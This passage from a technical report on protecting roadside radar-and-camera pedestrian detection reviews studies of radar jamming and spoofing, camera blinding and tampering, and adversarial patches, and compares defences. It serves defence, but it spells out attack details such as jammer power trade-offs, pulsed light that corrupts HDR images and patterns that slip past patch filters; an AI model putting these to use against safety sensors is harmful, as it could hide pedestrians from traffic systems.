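If the slopes differ by only 1 MHz per microsecond, the interfering chirp takes 25 microseconds to cross the band. That is longer than the radar's whole chirp, so no clean samples remain. Hunt and colleagues used interference with a very similar slope for their hiding attack, and report that it is not detectable in the time-domain signal, where most repair methods try to detect it. Deleting corrupted samples also fails against a jammer that transmits continuous noise across the radar's band, because the noise corrupts every sample.

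Jin and Cao subtract the interference instead of deleting it, using the negative beat frequencies to estimate the interference in the positive ones. The method worked in simulation and in an experiment with interference between car radars. It relies on the interference being correlated between positive and negative frequencies, so a jammer whose noise differs between them would probably defeat it.

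Repair in software is therefore worth having for ordinary traffic, where the slopes usually differ. It also makes the next defence work better.

### Changing frequency

A radar can move to a part of the band without interference. The open questions are how often it should move, and whether it should move at random or only after detecting interference. Two simulations from 2026 compare the options for cars on a motorway.

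In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues simulated 8 km of motorway with three lanes each way and 60, 150 or 270 vehicles per kilometre. Every vehicle had either one front radar, with chirps 150 MHz wide, or four corner radars, with chirps 1.5 GHz wide. All radars of one type used the same settings, which makes interference most harmful. They counted a frame as lost if 5% of its chirps collided with another radar's, and a radar as failed after three lost frames in a row.

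Choosing a new random frequency for every frame always did at least as well as keeping the same one. Choosing one for every chirp did far better in a wide band and worse in a narrow one. According to the simulation's formulas, this is because two random choices overlap more often in a narrow band. With 150 MHz chirps, they overlap by half or more about 5% of the time in a 3 GHz band and 17% of the time in a 1 GHz band. About half of those overlaps are also close enough in time to do damage.

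A neighbour that transmits throughout the frame spoils about 3% of chirps in the wide band, and the frame is still usable. In the narrow band it spoils 9%, which is enough to make every frame unusable if the radar hops on every chirp. If the radar hopped once per frame instead, it would lose only one frame in six.

With less than 1.5 GHz available and more than 20 potential interferers, the probability of three lost frames in a row was well above 50% for both methods. Assigning frequencies by compass direction mostly made things worse, because it halved the band each radar could use. Cutting the share of time spent transmitting from 50% to 25% made failures about ten times rarer.

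The receiver's tolerance for corrupted chirps matters as much as the hopping. Bazzi and colleagues found that chirp-by-chirp hopping in 3 GHz almost eliminated failures for the front radars if they could work with just under 10% of their chirps corrupted, instead of 5%. A radar that repairs its signal before looking for objects would tolerate more corruption.

In *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies*, Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026) then tested radars that change frequency only when they detect interference. There were 150 vehicles per kilometre, each with one front and four corner radars, and a frame now counted as lost only when 20% of its chirps were corrupted. With collision avoidance, the radar listens in the pause between frames and changes frequency if it measures too much power. With collision detection, it counts corrupted chirps while it transmits and changes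 frequency when they reach a limit.

For the front radars, collision detection worked best in a narrow band and avoidance worked better in a wider one. Hopping on every chirp worked best only when the band was very wide, and Miccoli and colleagues consider it hard to build. With a listening threshold of −25 dBm, the radars behaved much like radars that never change frequency, while at −100 dBm they found free channels far more often. The corner radars, with their wide chirps, gained less. For them, avoidance beat hopping once per frame only with more than 6 GHz available, which is more than the whole 77–81 GHz band.

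A wider chirp helps a roadside radar separate the woman from the van but leaves it less room to hop between frequencies. The 150 MHz chirp, which has the same 1 m resolution as the A9 radars, fits several times into the 1 GHz between 76 and 77 GHz. The 1.5 GHz chirp resolves 10 cm but is too wide for that band.

The motorway results need adjusting for a roadside radar. The simulated front radar fails after a gap of three frames, or 77 milliseconds, whereas the site can tolerate 1.5 seconds, about 58 such frames. But Bazzi and colleagues compare the time between failures with the 8 hours and 22 minutes a week that people spend in a car, and a roadside radar runs all week. One failure a year for a driver therefore corresponds to one every 18 days for the roadside radar. Cars queuing at a red light also face the mast for a minute at a time, and a radar that never changes frequency could stay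 in collision with the same neighbouring radar throughout.

### What carries over to a deliberate jammer

Car radars that interfere by accident do not react when the victim radar changes frequency, but a jammer may. Whether a method for handling accidental interference also works against jamming depends on how the jammer behaves.

If the jammer stays on one frequency, as a faulty transmitter or a crude device might, the methods above still work. Collision avoidance or detection moves the radar off that frequency within a frame or two, and the site loses almost nothing.

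A jammer that follows the radar's frequency hops removes most of the gain. A radar that hops only after detecting a collision has already lost that frame, so a jammer that quickly finds the new frequency can spoil frame after frame. Hopping on every chirp gives the jammer far less time, but perhaps still enough. *Who is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) studied roadside attacks on a car's 60 GHz radar and estimated that good hardware recognises the start of a known chirp in 1 to 3 microseconds. The front-radar chirps in the simulations last 5.1 microseconds, so a fast jammer would still reach part of each one.

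A jammer that fills the whole band leaves the radar no clear frequency to hop to, but it must spread its limited power over more spectrum. Against the 200 m radar, a jammer covering only the radar's 150 MHz produces an interference-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. If the radar can hop anywhere within 1 GHz, the jammer must cover nearly seven times as much spectrum, and the ratio falls to about 12 dB. The radar's range is then 100 m instead of 63 m, and its range for pedestrians is 32 m instead of 20 m, just enough to detect the woman at 30 m. A jammer with seven times the power cancels that gain.

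Hunt and colleagues tested an attacker that adapts to the radar's defence. The victim radar shifted the start of each frame at random by up to about 3 microseconds, and the attack that placed false objects at chosen distances stopped working properly. The attacker then tested for randomisation and, on finding it, spread the interference over about 1,000 m of distance and 200 m/s of speed, which kept the real car hidden. Interference spread that widely should at least show up in a noise monitor that measures after the signal processing.

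Of the methods for reducing interference between radars, those that rely on cooperation are the least useful against jamming. Longman and colleagues simulated four methods on a six-lane motorway, where the detection rate of unprotected radars fell from over 95% in light traffic to below 20% in the worst cases. Random delays between chirps made almost no difference, and giving radars different polarisations or frequency bands helped only somewhat. A shared schedule of times and frequencies worked, with radars synchronised by a common clock such as satellite navigation. But a jammer doesn't follow the schedule, and if it also jams satellite signals, it can deprive the radars of that clock.

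Hopping protects well against interference from traffic and careless transmitters, and it makes deliberate jamming harder, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker with enough power. None of the simulations includes a fixed radar under deliberate attack, and legal limits on transmitting jamming signals make a street test hard to run.

### Cancelling one direction

A radar with several receiving antennas can reject a signal based on its direction, which hopping cannot do. A wave from the side reaches each antenna at a slightly different moment. The software uses these differences to weight and add the antenna signals so that waves from one chosen direction, called a null, cancel out. *BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) lists this kind of beamforming among the known ways to counter interference but does not test it.

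Steering a null toward the jammer is attractive for a roadside radar because a parked jammer stays in one direction, so the null does not have to move. The method also works against noise that fills the whole band.

Nulling a jammer also blinds the radar to everything else in a wedge around the jammer's direction. With N antennas spaced half a wavelength apart, the radar separates directions about 2/N radians apart. For eight antennas that is 14 degrees, or about 7 m across at a distance of 30 m. An attacker could park a car carrying a jammer in line with a pedestrian crossing, and the null would then hide the crossing. The site must therefore treat the wedge as unobserved rather than empty.

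N antennas can form at most N − 1 nulls, so several jammers in different directions can use them up, and each null removes more of the radar's view. A null also doesn't help a saturated receiver, because the software forms it after saturation has distorted the signal. Nulling may also fail against related signals sent from two positions. Sun and colleagues transmitted such signals from −10 and +7 degrees, and the radar reported one object at 4 degrees. A null steered by that estimate would point at neither transmitter.

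Until someone tests nulling at a junction, it makes sense to treat it as a way to recover part of the radar's view when there is a single jammer. Even when nulling fails, the direction estimate helps a maintenance crew or the police find the jammer.

### A second radar, elsewhere or in another band

Another radar on the far side of the junction can watch the same crossing from behind the jammer. Radar antennas are much less sensitive outside their main field of view, so the second mast has to stand where the jammer falls outside its radar's view. Sun and colleagues found that their attack worked reliably within about 10 degrees of the car radar's axis and failed beyond that, but roadside radars may have a wider view. The front and corner radars in the simulations cover 30 and 60 degrees.

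A second radar needs its own mounting, power and data link, and the operator must combine the tracks from both, as Kohnert and colleagues did on the A9. Radars at the same site can also disturb each other. In the General Motors tests, radars with similar chirps interfered most, so the operator should give neighbouring radars different chirp slopes or frequencies, or let them transmit in turn. To jam both radars, an attacker needs a transmitter in front of each, or one in view of both.

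Adding a second radar in a different band also helps, because each receiver filters out signals far from its own frequencies. An attacker then needs equipment for both bands, and hardware for the 77–81 GHz range is expensive. Hunt and colleagues put the cost of the frequency-converting parts alone at tens of thousands of dollars. The protection holds even if both radars are on the same mast, though cutting a shared cable would still disable both.

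The choice of bands is limited. Hunt and colleagues describe 76–77 GHz as the band for long-range vehicle radar and 77–81 GHz as the one for shorter ranges. Rules vary by region, and permission for radar on vehicles may not cover a radar on a pole, so the operator should check with the national regulator before ordering. The A9 test and Anowar's design both use 77 GHz. The car that Sun and colleagues attacked had a 60 GHz radar, and the BlueFMCW simulation uses 24 GHz.

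Both 2026 simulations assumed radars near 140 GHz, where the industry is seeking more spectrum. Miccoli and colleagues cite a European Commission decision of April 2026 that harmonises the use of 116–260 GHz for radar and similar equipment. The decision could eventually give a site a second band with several gigahertz to hop in, but a site built now has to use the lower bands.

If both radars are jammed, the camera is on its own, and the site has to say so in its messages.

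### Spoofing needs different defences

Unlike a noise jammer, a spoofer sends an imitation of the radar's chirp, timed to pass for an echo, and need not raise the noise floor. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, consider jamming easy to detect and spoofing much harder to detect. They made a radar register a car ahead braking, with the distance falling from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds and the speed and distance consistent throughout. The radar and spoofer were connected by 15 m cables and operated at 1 GHz, so the test demonstrates the signal processing but not transmission over the air.

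False objects are mainly a nuisance to a roadside site until the attacker also hides real ones. Hunt and colleagues hid a real car from the radar and inserted a false one elsewhere, so the radar reported a car moving towards it while the real one drove away. The false car also kept the list of objects from being suspiciously empty.

A spoofer must time its signal precisely to place a false object, and randomising the radar's waveform makes that harder. Hunt and colleagues calculate that a timing error of 20 nanoseconds displaces a false object by 3 m. BlueFMCW cuts each chirp into pieces and transmits them in a random order, which the radar uses to reassemble its own echoes at full resolution. Because the spoofer doesn't know the order, its false echo lands at a different frequency in each piece and spreads out.

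Moon and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, with 32 pieces per chirp and one to ten attacking or interfering radars. The real object's signal was a median of about 19 dB stronger than the strongest false one, compared with about 2 dB for a conventional radar. A poor choice of chirp slope reduced this margin by 7 dB because the false echoes then kept appearing at the same two frequencies.

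The spoofer's energy remains in the receiver, however. Moon and colleagues found that the increase in noise was almost the same for both kinds of radar. BlueFMCW turns a false object into a higher noise floor, so it offers no protection against jamming, and a strong spoofer can still hide a pedestrian's echo in the noise. The trade-off is worthwhile for a roadside site, which can measure a raised noise floor but cannot easily recognise a convincing false car.

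In a challenge-response test, the radar randomly changes part of each chirp and checks that the echo carries the change. When Sun and colleagues varied the starting phase, the false object smeared out instead of forming a peak. Varying the starting frequency also worked. The attacker in the phase test kept transmitting with a constant phase, so the result is weak evidence that the method would stop an attacker who measures each chirp and responds to it. Komissarov and Wool add that random phases need extra circuitry and introduce errors.

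The practical obstacle to randomisation is finding a radar that supports it. In 2023, Hunt and colleagues wrote that no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported small random changes to chirp period, slope and frame duration. Three years later, Miccoli and colleagues still think that radars on the market probably keep a fixed starting frequency. An operator who asks suppliers for randomisation may only be able to get a radar that changes frequency with each frame.

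Some checks need no new waveform. Komissarov and Wool suggest looking for a jump in signal strength within a frame, because their attacker used the first few chirps to synchronise before transmitting at full power. Rain or a fading signal can produce a similar jump. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,000 clean signals to recognise the statistical traces of spoofing. They report 98.9% accuracy, but all 3,000 of their test signals were under attack, so the figure measures how often the classifier catches an attack, not how often it raises a false alarm. Even no false alarms on 3,000 clean signals would only show that the false-alarm rate is probably below one in a thousand. At ten checks a second, that would still allow more than 800 false alarms a day, while the site can tolerate about one.

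## Noticing that a camera is covered or dazzled

A jammed radar shows a higher noise level, but a camera has no such reading. When a bag covers the lens, the camera keeps sending images at the usual rate, so the failure can go undetected. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) point out in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* that other stations' software for detecting dishonest senders could also mistake a blinded station for one, because the station omits objects it should have reported. The cabinet computer therefore has to test the images themselves.

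### What each attack does to the image

Each pixel in a typical camera image has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A strong light aimed at the lens drives pixels to 255 and hides whatever is behind the glare. The simplest test measures the share of pixels near 255 and compares it with the usual share at that time of day. But automatic exposure control responds to the light by darkening the whole image. A pedestrian in dark clothes can then disappear into the background while few pixels are near 255, so the site should also count pixels near 0.

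Covering a lens with a bag or paint removes edges from the image, the sharp changes in brightness at kerbs, lane markings and poles. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, measure edges by averaging the brightness difference between neighbouring pixels. Their detector flags a possible cover when this measure falls below 45% of its average over the last 12 normal images. Paint on part of the lens may hardly change the measure for the whole image, so a roadside site should calculate it separately for each important zone, such as the crossing and the pavement beside it.

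Defocus also weakens edges but barely changes the average brightness. Ma and colleagues' covering test misses most defocused images because, to avoid reacting to changes in lighting, it also requires the average brightness to shift by 20 to 45 levels. A site that needs to detect defocus has to act on the loss of edges alone.

A camera that someone has turned away produces a sharp, well-lit image of the wrong place. To detect this, the software stores the positions of fixed landmarks, such as the corners of a stop line, and checks whether they have moved. Small turns matter because the site calculates a person's position from the angle at which she appears. A camera at height h places a person who appears at a downward angle α at a distance of

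d = h/tan α

From a camera 5 m up, a person 30 m away appears 9.5° below the horizontal. If the camera has tipped down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for this, it uses 8.5° and places the person more than 3 m too far away. A one-degree turn to the side shifts the calculated position by only about 0.5 m. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60°, either movement shifts the landmarks about 21 pixels, which is easy to measure.

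### Why a fixed camera is easier to check

A car's camera may see as few edges in a tunnel or in front of a plain wall as it would with a covered lens, but a roadside camera's view stays the same. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) explains that tamper detectors rely on some property of the image staying constant, usually the background, the edges or distinctive corner points. The idea dates back to at least 2006, when Ribnick, Atev and colleagues compared older video frames with recent ones in *Real-Time Detection of Camera Tampering*.

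The stored reference has to adapt to changing daylight without adapting to an attack. If the software updates it with every new image, a bag left on the lens soon becomes the reference and the alarm stops. When Ma and colleagues tested a lasting cover, the alarm stopped in every clip with this method, but continued in every clip when they updated the reference only with images that had raised no alarm.

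Even this reference adapts to dirt that builds up over weeks, because each image differs very little from the previous twelve. The site therefore also needs a permanent set of images taken when it opened. *Camera Tampering Detection for Outdoor IoT Systems* (Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster, 2026) used eight reference images, which covered night, morning, noon and evening, and sunny, windy, cloudy and rainy weather.

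Because the camera's view is fixed, old footage of the same junction would pass all these tests if it were fed into the cabinet in place of live video. The site therefore also needs to compare the camera's output with the radar's.

### Headlights, low sun, fog and dirt

Many ordinary disturbances look like tampering. Mantini and Shah list sunlight reflected into the lens, dust, strong wind that turns the camera, and day/night cameras that fail to refocus after switching modes. *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms* (2016) adds fog and water droplets, which blur the image. Landmarks also shift in the image without an attack. *RECO* (2026), a study of roadside cameras, attributes lasting shifts to heat, structural change and remounting, and brief ones to vibration. Averaging landmark positions over a second or two removes much of the effect of vibration.

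An alarm with a natural cause can still be useful to a passing car. If fog or low sun hides the crossing, the camera cannot detect a pedestrian there, so the site should send vehicles the same warning as for an attack. False alarms come from changes that leave people visible, such as a sweep of headlights or the switch to night mode.

Ma and colleagues suppress brightness alarms for a short time after a sudden change in light. In their generated test clips, this cut the false alarm rate from 77% to 22% for rapid brightness changes and from 23% to zero for day-night switches. The covering test keeps running during the suppression, so an attacker cannot flash a light and then cover the lens unnoticed. However, if the operator sets the threshold for suppression at or below the threshold for the alarm, every jump large enough to raise the alarm also suppresses it.

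Waiting for the disturbance to pass works for headlights but not always for lorries. A 16 m lorry at 50 km/h takes about 1.9 seconds to clear a 10 m zone, longer than the 1.5 seconds of slack calculated earlier. The site should therefore report the zone as unobserved as soon as its landmarks disappear, and call an engineer only if they stay hidden for minutes. Commercial products also check how long a change lasts. For example, Senstar's *Camera Tampering* raises an alarm when about 25% of the scene changes and stays changed for a set time.

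### How well tamper detection works

The best-known public test dataset is the University of Houston's *UHCTD*, which contains surveillance videos from two outdoor cameras. The weather and traffic are real, but the covering, defocus and camera movement were added by image processing.

Simple measurements were poor at detecting camera tampering in one test. Mantini and Shah tried ten of them on 24 hours of video in which a quarter of the images were tampered with. They scored each measurement by the probability that it ranks a tampered image as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The best scores were 0.67 for covering and 0.62 for defocus. They used a single threshold for day and night, and an adaptive one might have done better.

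The table compares more complete detectors. The last column converts the share of normal images flagged into time per day, assuming the rate stays the same all day.

| Detector | Test images | Tampered images found | Normal images flagged | False alarm time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' detector | One Houston camera | 2.8% | 4.9% | 1.2 hours |
| Houston's published AlexNet networks | One Houston camera | 86–88% | 28–29% | 7 hours |
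| ResNet-18 network, trained on the same camera | One Houston camera, later days | 89% | 4.9% | 1.2 hours |
| Attarha and colleagues' rules | Still images, real tampering | 91% | About 10% | 2.3 hours |
| Attarha and colleagues' network | Still images, real tampering | 99.7% | 0.2% | 2 minutes |

Only the last detector comes close to the limit set earlier of one five-minute false alarm a day. Its result is probably too optimistic, because the 2,400 training images and 1,200 test images come from the same ten-day collection. Attarha and colleagues warn that it would need a new set of images if somebody repositioned the camera.

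The ResNet-18 result has a similar limit. When Ma and colleagues applied the same network to the other Houston camera, it detected no tampering at any threshold that kept false alarms below 5%. An operator therefore has to collect images from each camera, including some taken while it is deliberately covered, defocused or turned.

A strict false-alarm filter can make a detector miss most covers. Ma and colleagues' detector found 94% of covers in clips they generated to match its settings, but just 8 of 192 in the Houston videos. Only nine of the 192 met its conditions on edges and brightness, and it found six of those nine. A roadside site could loosen the brightness condition and rely more on landmarks, which a covered lens hides at any brightness.

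Landmark matching also needs care. Ma and colleagues tried a standard method that picks corner points automatically, and it detected all six shifted clips but also flagged three of six normal ones. Attarha and colleagues' rules count an image as rotated only beyond 50°, which is far too coarse for a site where a one-degree turn can cause errors. Landmarks chosen by hand on kerbs and poles should be steadier than automatic ones, some of which fall on passing cars.

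Longer recordings give a better estimate of the false alarm rate. Ma and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in about nine hours of ordinary surveillance video, but that only shows, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.33 an hour, or eight a day. To show a rate below one a day with the same confidence, an operator needs three days without a false alarm. There is even less evidence on real attacks. Ma and colleagues found no public dataset of continuous video with physical tampering.

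### Blinding experiments, from lasers to pulsed light

The early experiments used vehicle cameras in laboratories. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) tested a windscreen-mounted driver-assistance camera with lights shone from 0.5 to 2 m away. An infrared light blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds in the dark, and it recovered 0.3 seconds after the light went off. It did not recover from a red laser. The *DEF CON whitepaper on Tesla sensor jamming* (2016) reported that a laser blinded a camera for about three seconds, and damaged it permanently when the beam hit the sensor for a few seconds from within half a metre. Infrared light had no effect on that camera, which the whitepaper attributed to the camera's filter.

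Like a jammer's signal, light from an ordinary lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp 10 m from a mast camera gives it a twenty-fifth of the light it would at 2 m. A laser beam spreads much less. In a test reported in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a laser rangefinder 10 m from the camera stopped the software from detecting a stop sign directly above the rangefinder.

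In the same test, with the camera's high dynamic range (HDR) mode on, the software detected the sign with a score of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. In this mode, a camera takes several exposures of different lengths and merges them into one image, so a short exposure can preserve detail that a bright light erases from a long one. The test covered only one object in one setting, but it suggests that HDR can restore detection under a steady light.

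Pulsed light can corrupt an HDR image by reaching some of the merged exposures more than others. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this indoors from 2 m in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. On a Wyze surveillance camera, steady light raised the median brightness from 11 to 68, but pulsed light lowered it to 9. A test that only looks for saturated pixels would miss this attack. The camera's low-visibility response, which switches on a spotlight or infrared lighting, started in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none with steady or randomly flashing light.

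Averages over the whole image can also hide the damage, which is another reason to test each zone separately. In an outdoor test with a driver-assistance camera in a parked car, the area around a traffic cone lost more than half its brightness in 23% of frames, although the image as a whole never did. In simulation, the attack weakened sharply beyond about 10 m and changed the brightness by less than about 8% in daytime. The case to test is therefore a mast camera at night, which Domeke and colleagues did not include.

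### Which measures restore sight

The tests of brightness, edges and landmarks only detect that the camera has lost its view. Exposure control can restore some of it. Against pulsed light, Domeke and colleagues discard any exposure with abnormal brightness before merging the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, the method rejected every corrupted exposure and no clean ones, and the median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. But they corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that affect several. The unoptimised prototype also adds 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow to process ten images a second.

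Commercial cameras do not give access to the separate exposures, so the manufacturer would have to build this in. Switching HDR off would only partly solve the problem, because a camera without it still lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30% of frames, compared with steady or randomly flashing light.

An infrared-blocking filter protects a camera from infrared light but not from a visible laser. Petit and colleagues note that security cameras remove the filter at night to use infrared illumination, which leaves them exposed when they are easiest to dazzle. They also suggest lenses that darken under intense light, but did not test them.

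A locked housing protects the focus ring and the mounting joint, and a hood keeps out some sun. A heater or wiper can clear snow and water from the housing's window, but none of these measures removes paint from it.

A second camera across the junction, aimed at the same crossing, keeps it in view when any of these attacks blinds the first. If the site reports a pedestrian whenever either camera detects one, it doesn't have to recognise that one camera is blind. Petit and colleagues measured a laser beam 1.5 mm wide at half a metre, so one narrow beam can dazzle only one camera at a time. A wider beam could hit two cameras side by side, but neither it nor low sun can shine straight into two cameras that face each other from opposite masts. The second camera protects only the area that both cover, and dense fog still blinds both.

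A camera that has been turned may need only recalibration. *MamV2XCalib* (2025) matches the roadside image with lidar points from a passing connected vehicle to work out where the camera now points. Roadside cameras usually hang on hinges, so they mostly rotate rather than change position. The method helps only if the crossing is still in view. It also makes the site depend on the vehicle's data, so an operator should accept a new calibration only when several vehicles produce the same result.

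## Finding and removing adversarial patches in the image

An adversarial patch leaves brightness, edges and landmarks almost unchanged, so tests for a covered or dazzled camera don't detect it. The site needs software that searches specifically for such patches.

Most patch-removal software processes the image before the detector does. It locates a suspicious area and fills it with black, so the detector has to recognise a person in a patterned shirt from the head, arms and legs. Other defences run the detector several times on partly blanked copies of the image and compare the results. The methods differ mainly in their criteria for a suspicious area, which also determine which patterns they miss.

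### Training a network on known patches

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the YOLOv5 detector into a patch detector by giving it a single class, "patch". Its dataset of 9,266 images contains 25 patch patterns. Fifteen are natural-looking patches, which resemble an ordinary picture, such as a photo of a dog, so that people don't notice them.

Wu and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings. They therefore trained the network on a sharpened copy of each image as well as the original. The sharpened copy is

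G(x) = x − ∇²x

where x is the image and ∇²x, the Laplacian, measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. Sharpening adds fine detail to the surroundings, so the network cannot find the patch just by picking the busiest area. The training also penalises the network when its internal features for the two copies differ.

In use, NAPGuard blurs ordinary scenery before it looks for patches. It removes the fine detail from the image with a Fourier transform, marks the pixels that are still much brighter than average, and blurs those areas in the original. This step added only about one point of average precision (AP) for natural-looking patches. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on sharpened copies, which raised AP from about 53% to 91%. AP here measures how well the network finds the patch, not whether the site then finds the person.

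Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the site's own YOLO detector, so it needs no separate network. SAC ("segment and complete") uses a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as patch or not and can therefore follow an irregular outline. NAPGuard draws rectangles around patches.

All these networks depend on the patches in their training data. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, detection of people wearing a cloak-type pattern reached only 4% AP after SAC had processed the images.

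### Measuring properties that patches share

Some methods need no training on patches because they look for properties that most patches have. LGS ("local gradients smoothing") compares neighbouring pixels in small overlapping blocks and treats a block with many abrupt changes as part of a patch. Jedi measures entropy, the variety of pixel values in an area. In its simplest form this is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

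where p is the share of pixels with each brightness value. A uniform grey block has an entropy of 0 bits, a block with four values in equal shares has 2 bits, and one in which all 256 values are equally common has 8. Jedi marks areas of high entropy, uses a small network to complete their outline, and fills them in from the surrounding pixels.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, point out that smooth patterns escape both methods, and that Jedi also has trouble with complex backgrounds. Junctions have many of these, such as trees, brickwork and shop signs. Since a roadside camera does not move, the operator could store the normal entropy of each part of the view and look for changes, though nobody appears to have tested this.

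For each of the detector's internal features, Z-Mask calculates z = (a − μ)/σ, where a is the current activation and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation on clean images. It then covers the pixels that produce extreme values. A site could calculate μ and σ from its own recordings.

PAD relies on two other properties of a patch: it usually has little to do with the objects around it, and its texture differs from theirs. PAD turns these differences into a heat map of the image and combines it with the output of the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network. It then applies a threshold that adapts to the image, removes isolated specks, and blacks out what remains.

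*PAD* (2024) removes specks, which could make it miss small patches at a roadside site. It sets the size of the basic filter to the image's shorter side divided by 80 and makes the first filter twice that size. In a 1280-by-720 image, the first filter is 18 pixels wide and deletes any marked area too small to contain it. A distant pedestrian may be only 30 pixels wide, so a pattern on the chest could be narrower than the filter and be deleted as noise.

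General image filters need even less computation, but their effects are unpredictable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several on vehicle data, mostly against small pixel changes rather than printed patches. Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, raised AP for stop signs from 73% to 85% under one attack. But when the only disturbance was random noise, randomly resizing and padding the image increased a driver-assistance system's average error in judging the distance to a car 60 to 80 m ahead from 0.14 m to 24 m.

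### Learning what a clean image looks like

NutNet, proposed by Lin and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder needs no examples of patches. After training only on clean images, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and adversarial patterns badly.

NutNet cuts the image into blocks about the size of a typical patch, because a small patch would hardly change a comparison of the whole image. Its autoencoder rebuilds each block, and NutNet compares the copy with the original. Where the difference is too large, it paints the area grey before passing the image to the detector. Lin and colleagues also deliberately made the autoencoder bad at rebuilding anything other than normal images, so that an attacker would struggle to design a pattern that it reproduces accurately.

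NutNet's network has about 5,000 parameters, while SAC has a million. In tests with six detectors, NutNet raised AP under hiding attacks from 49% to 73%. It cut AP under appearing attacks from 80% to 2%, which is an improvement because the "person" in these attacks does not exist.

A roadside camera suits this method because it provides a steady supply of clean images of one scene. The operator could retrain the autoencoder on footage taken at the site in all seasons and at night. However, the autoencoder might also fail to rebuild harmless objects it has not seen before, such as a carnival costume or a new advertisement on a bus, and the software would then cover them.

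DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from text. The model uses one text prompt to locate the patch and another to redraw the area behind it. Zheng and colleagues reconstructed parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete, so their results may understate how well it works.

### Defences with a guarantee

The methods described so far are empirical, meaning they worked against the patterns researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can hide a given object, even if the attacker knows the defence.

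DetectorGuard runs a second network alongside the object detector. Each of this network's local decisions depends on a small window of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the windows it touches. If the other windows indicate an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. It does not remove the patch or locate it precisely, but an alarm is enough for a site to stop reporting a clear road.

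ObjectSeeker tries to recover the hidden person. It draws a line across the image, blanks everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest. It repeats this for the other side and for many other horizontal and vertical lines. If a pedestrian has a patch on the chest, blanking everything above a horizontal line just below the patch removes the pattern and leaves the legs. If the detector recognises a person from the legs, ObjectSeeker adds the new detection box to the results, unless it largely coincides with a box from the full image.

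The proof covers a person only if this works for every place where a patch of the assumed size could be. It therefore depends on several conditions:

- The attacker uses no more patches than the proof assumes, and none is larger than the assumed size.
- Some line leaves enough of the person visible, which a pattern covering the whole coat would prevent.
- The detector recognises people from parts of their bodies, which is much harder when the whole person is 30 pixels wide.

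Researchers can check these conditions only on labelled test images. An operator would learn what share of the pedestrians in those images the proof covers, but not whether it covers a particular pedestrian at the roadside.

The computing load is also high. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines, which requires at least 60 extra detector runs per image. With a detector that takes 10 ms per run, that adds at least 0.6 seconds. The load also grows exponentially with the number of patches. *PatchCURE* (2024), which explores compromises that need less computation, reports that strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

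Against one strong attack on the YOLOv3 detector, ObjectSeeker raised average precision from 32% to 69%, DetectorGuard to 68% and NutNet to 87%. However, the attack patterns were not designed to defeat any of these defences, and a proof of robustness is valuable because it also holds against patterns that are.

### How the defences compare

Zheng and colleagues ran their comparison on 1,000 photographs of people from two public datasets. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches and applied each patch to every photograph, giving 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. In the hiding attacks, every person in the picture carried the patch. The attacker had a full copy of the detector, so the results without a defense are close to the worst case.

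The table gives the AP for people at an overlap of 0.5. The "lowest" column gives the worst result across all combinations of detector and attack in the main comparison.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP without patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | 92.7% | – |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 89.4% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 91.4% | About 32 s |
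| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 92.7% | 59 or 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 86.6% | 82 or 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% | 92.7% | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 92.7% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 87.9% | Over 300 ms |
| Z-Mask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 91.0% | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 86.6% | Over 1 s |

The best three are almost level on average, but the results vary a lot between detectors.

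| Detector | No defence | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7% | 64.8% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.4% | 88.5% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv4 | 40.0% | 86.6% | 75.6% | 82.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0% | 83.9% | 82.3% | 80.9% |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 63.7% |
| SSD | 16.6% | 65.5% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
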